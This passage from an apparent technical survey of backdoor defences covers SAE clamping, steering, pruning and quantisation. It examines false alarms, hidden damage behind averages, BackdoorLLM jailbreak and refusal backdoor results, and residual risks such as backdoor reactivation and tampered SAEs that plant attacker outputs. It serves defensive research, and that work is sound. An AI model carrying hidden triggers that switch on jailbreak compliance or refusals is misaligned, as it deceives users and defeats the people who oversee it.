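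Small errors are more likely to break long outputs. Suppose the reconstruction gives each token a 0.5% chance of breaking the output. A one-token answer would almost always be intact, but a 200-token program would be intact only $0.995^{200}\approx37\%$ of the time. Tests in which the model answers with a single label could miss this problem.

Base Clamp avoids this damage by adding the reconstruction error back. The Gaperon zeroing tests did not add it back, so a deployed version could suffer damage like that in the HumanEval tests.

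### False alarms

A detector can limit collateral damage by switching the intervention on only for suspicious inputs. Let $q$ be the share of clean inputs it flags, $a$ the model's normal accuracy on those inputs and $b$ its accuracy on them with the intervention running. The loss of clean accuracy is

$$q\,(a-b)$$

If the system rejects every flagged input, as the cosine rule may do, $b=0$ and the system loses a correct answer whenever it falsely flags an input the model would have got right.

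The detector also limits how much protection the intervention can give. The next table uses the classifier built from shared SAE features, with the detection rates estimated from its AUROC in the previous section. It assumes that steering lowers accuracy by 10 points on the clean prompts it reaches, that it stops every attack it reaches, and that the original ASR is 100%.

| Clean prompts flagged | Triggered prompts caught | Loss of clean accuracy | Remaining ASR |
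|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 0.5 points | 70% |
| 39% | 80% | 3.9 points | 20% |
| All, without a detector | All | 10 points | 0% |

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If a service receives a million queries and 100 of them are triggered, a detector that catches 95% of triggered queries and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would catch 95 attacks and flag about 50,000 clean queries, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. A test set with equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs gives the same two percentages, but readers could easily miss how many alarms would be false in deployment.

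A detector's mistake has longer-lasting effects when it triggers a permanent repair. With TTBD, pruning based on wrongly chosen images would lower accuracy for every later user.

### Damage that an average hides

Suppose a classifier correctly labels all 200 images of a rare class in a 10,000-image test set, but misclassifies half of them after a repair. Those 100 new errors lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point, while accuracy on the rare class falls from 100% to 50%.

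The same arithmetic applies to any group of inputs. If group $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the test and its accuracy changes by $\Delta_c$, the overall change is

$$\Delta=\sum_c w_c\,\Delta_c$$

If 1% of a test is in German, a model that loses all its ability in German scores at most one point lower. If the test contains no German, the model's score does not change. This is a particular concern for the Gaperon models, whose triggers share components with ordinary French and German.

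A small drop in accuracy can hide a larger number of new errors. Suppose a repair turns 300 right answers wrong and 200 wrong answers right in a test of 10,000 inputs. Accuracy falls by one point, but 3% of inputs now get a worse answer. A defender can find these cases by comparing the model's answers before and after the repair on each input.

A model's answers can also become skewed towards one option, which a single accuracy score does not show. The steered model in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* became far more likely to choose answer C on MMLU. A model that always chose C would still score 25% on a four-option test with equal numbers of each correct answer.

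Perplexity, the usual measure for ordinary text, can hide rare failures too. It depends on the average log-probability of the tokens, so if 1% of tokens become ten times less likely, perplexity rises by only 2.3% ($10^{0.01}\approx1.023$). That increase could mean that the model is slightly worse at everything, or much worse at something rare, such as writing in a particular programming language.

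### What the BackdoorLLM benchmark measured

Shared benchmarks could make these drops in clean performance easier to compare, but they do not yet cover freezing well. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven defences on backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, none of which freezes features at run time. Pruning is the closest, and perplexity is the only measure of clean performance.

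Against backdoors that cause refusals, pruning reduced the average attack success rate from 84.1% to 27.2% but raised perplexity from 7.66 to 11.93. The fine-tuning method CROW reduced the attack success rate to 4.7% and left perplexity unchanged. Pruning might have done better with a more precise way of choosing what to remove, such as SafeSeek's.

The benchmark's results for jailbreak backdoors need correcting. Its table of defences lists an average attack success rate (ASR) of 96.1% without a defence and 85.7% after pruning. But all five "no defence" figures are identical to those for a different task, sentiment misclassification, in an earlier table, which lists an average of 84.2% for jailbreaks. If the earlier figures are right, pruning did not reduce the jailbreak success rate at all.

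Li and colleagues also measured how often the backdoored models complied with harmful requests without the trigger, and the average was 33.3%. Removing the trigger's effect completely would therefore leave an ASR of about 33% rather than zero. CleanGen, the best defence against jailbreaks, left an ASR of 42.2%, so it may have removed most of the backdoor's effect. A defence that pushed the ASR far below 33% would be changing how the model responds to harmful requests in general, which could be welcome but is separate from removing the backdoor.

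### Compressed models

Many operators quantise a model before deployment, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested whether five defences could still detect a BadNets backdoor after quantisation. They used two ResNet-18 image classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB traffic signs.

| Model and precision | Clean accuracy | ASR | Defences that detected the backdoor |
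|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | 1 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | 0 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10, simulated 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | 0 of 5 |
| GTSRB, 32-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | 1 of 5 |
| GTSRB, 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | 0 of 5 |
| GTSRB, simulated 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | 1 of 5 |

8-bit quantisation reduces the detection rate of every defence to zero, as the paper's abstract says, but four of the five had already failed at full precision. Quantisation broke only Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the network choose each class. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor.

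On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the change for the attacker's target class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 over all classes. On the 8-bit model, the size was exactly 27.9 for all ten classes, which suggests that the search had stopped receiving useful gradients, not that the backdoor had become better hidden. The quantisation may also have been mild. The PyTorch function that Pandey and Ye used normally converts fully connected layers but not convolutions, so most of each network probably stayed at full precision.

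Pandey and Ye tested detection, not freezing, and advise running it before quantising the model. A defender should also run MMAC, UNIT and the neural polarizer before quantising, because all three use gradients to learn their caps or filters.

The defender then has to check that the caps still fit the compressed model. With simulated 4-bit weights, the CIFAR-10 network lost 38 points of accuracy. Its internal values must have changed substantially, so a cap or mean from the original network could be badly wrong. A mean is easy to recalculate by running the compressed model on clean inputs. Learned caps are harder to update, and an SAE trained on the original model may reconstruct the compressed one less accurately. The comparison table does not cover any of these cases.

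Compression alone is not a defence. In the BackdoorLLM tests, quantisation reduced the average attack success rate of refusal backdoors only from 84.1% to 81.5%, and the rate rose for two of the five attacks.

### Risks that remain after a successful test

A low ASR does not prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) found that attackers could reactivate backdoors that survived in defended image models. Inspecting the weights may not reveal the backdoor either. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) proved that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can reliably detect certain backdoors in image classifiers. The defence can also introduce a new backdoor. Ahlers and colleagues showed that a tampered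 SAE can make an otherwise unmodified language model produce an attacker's output.
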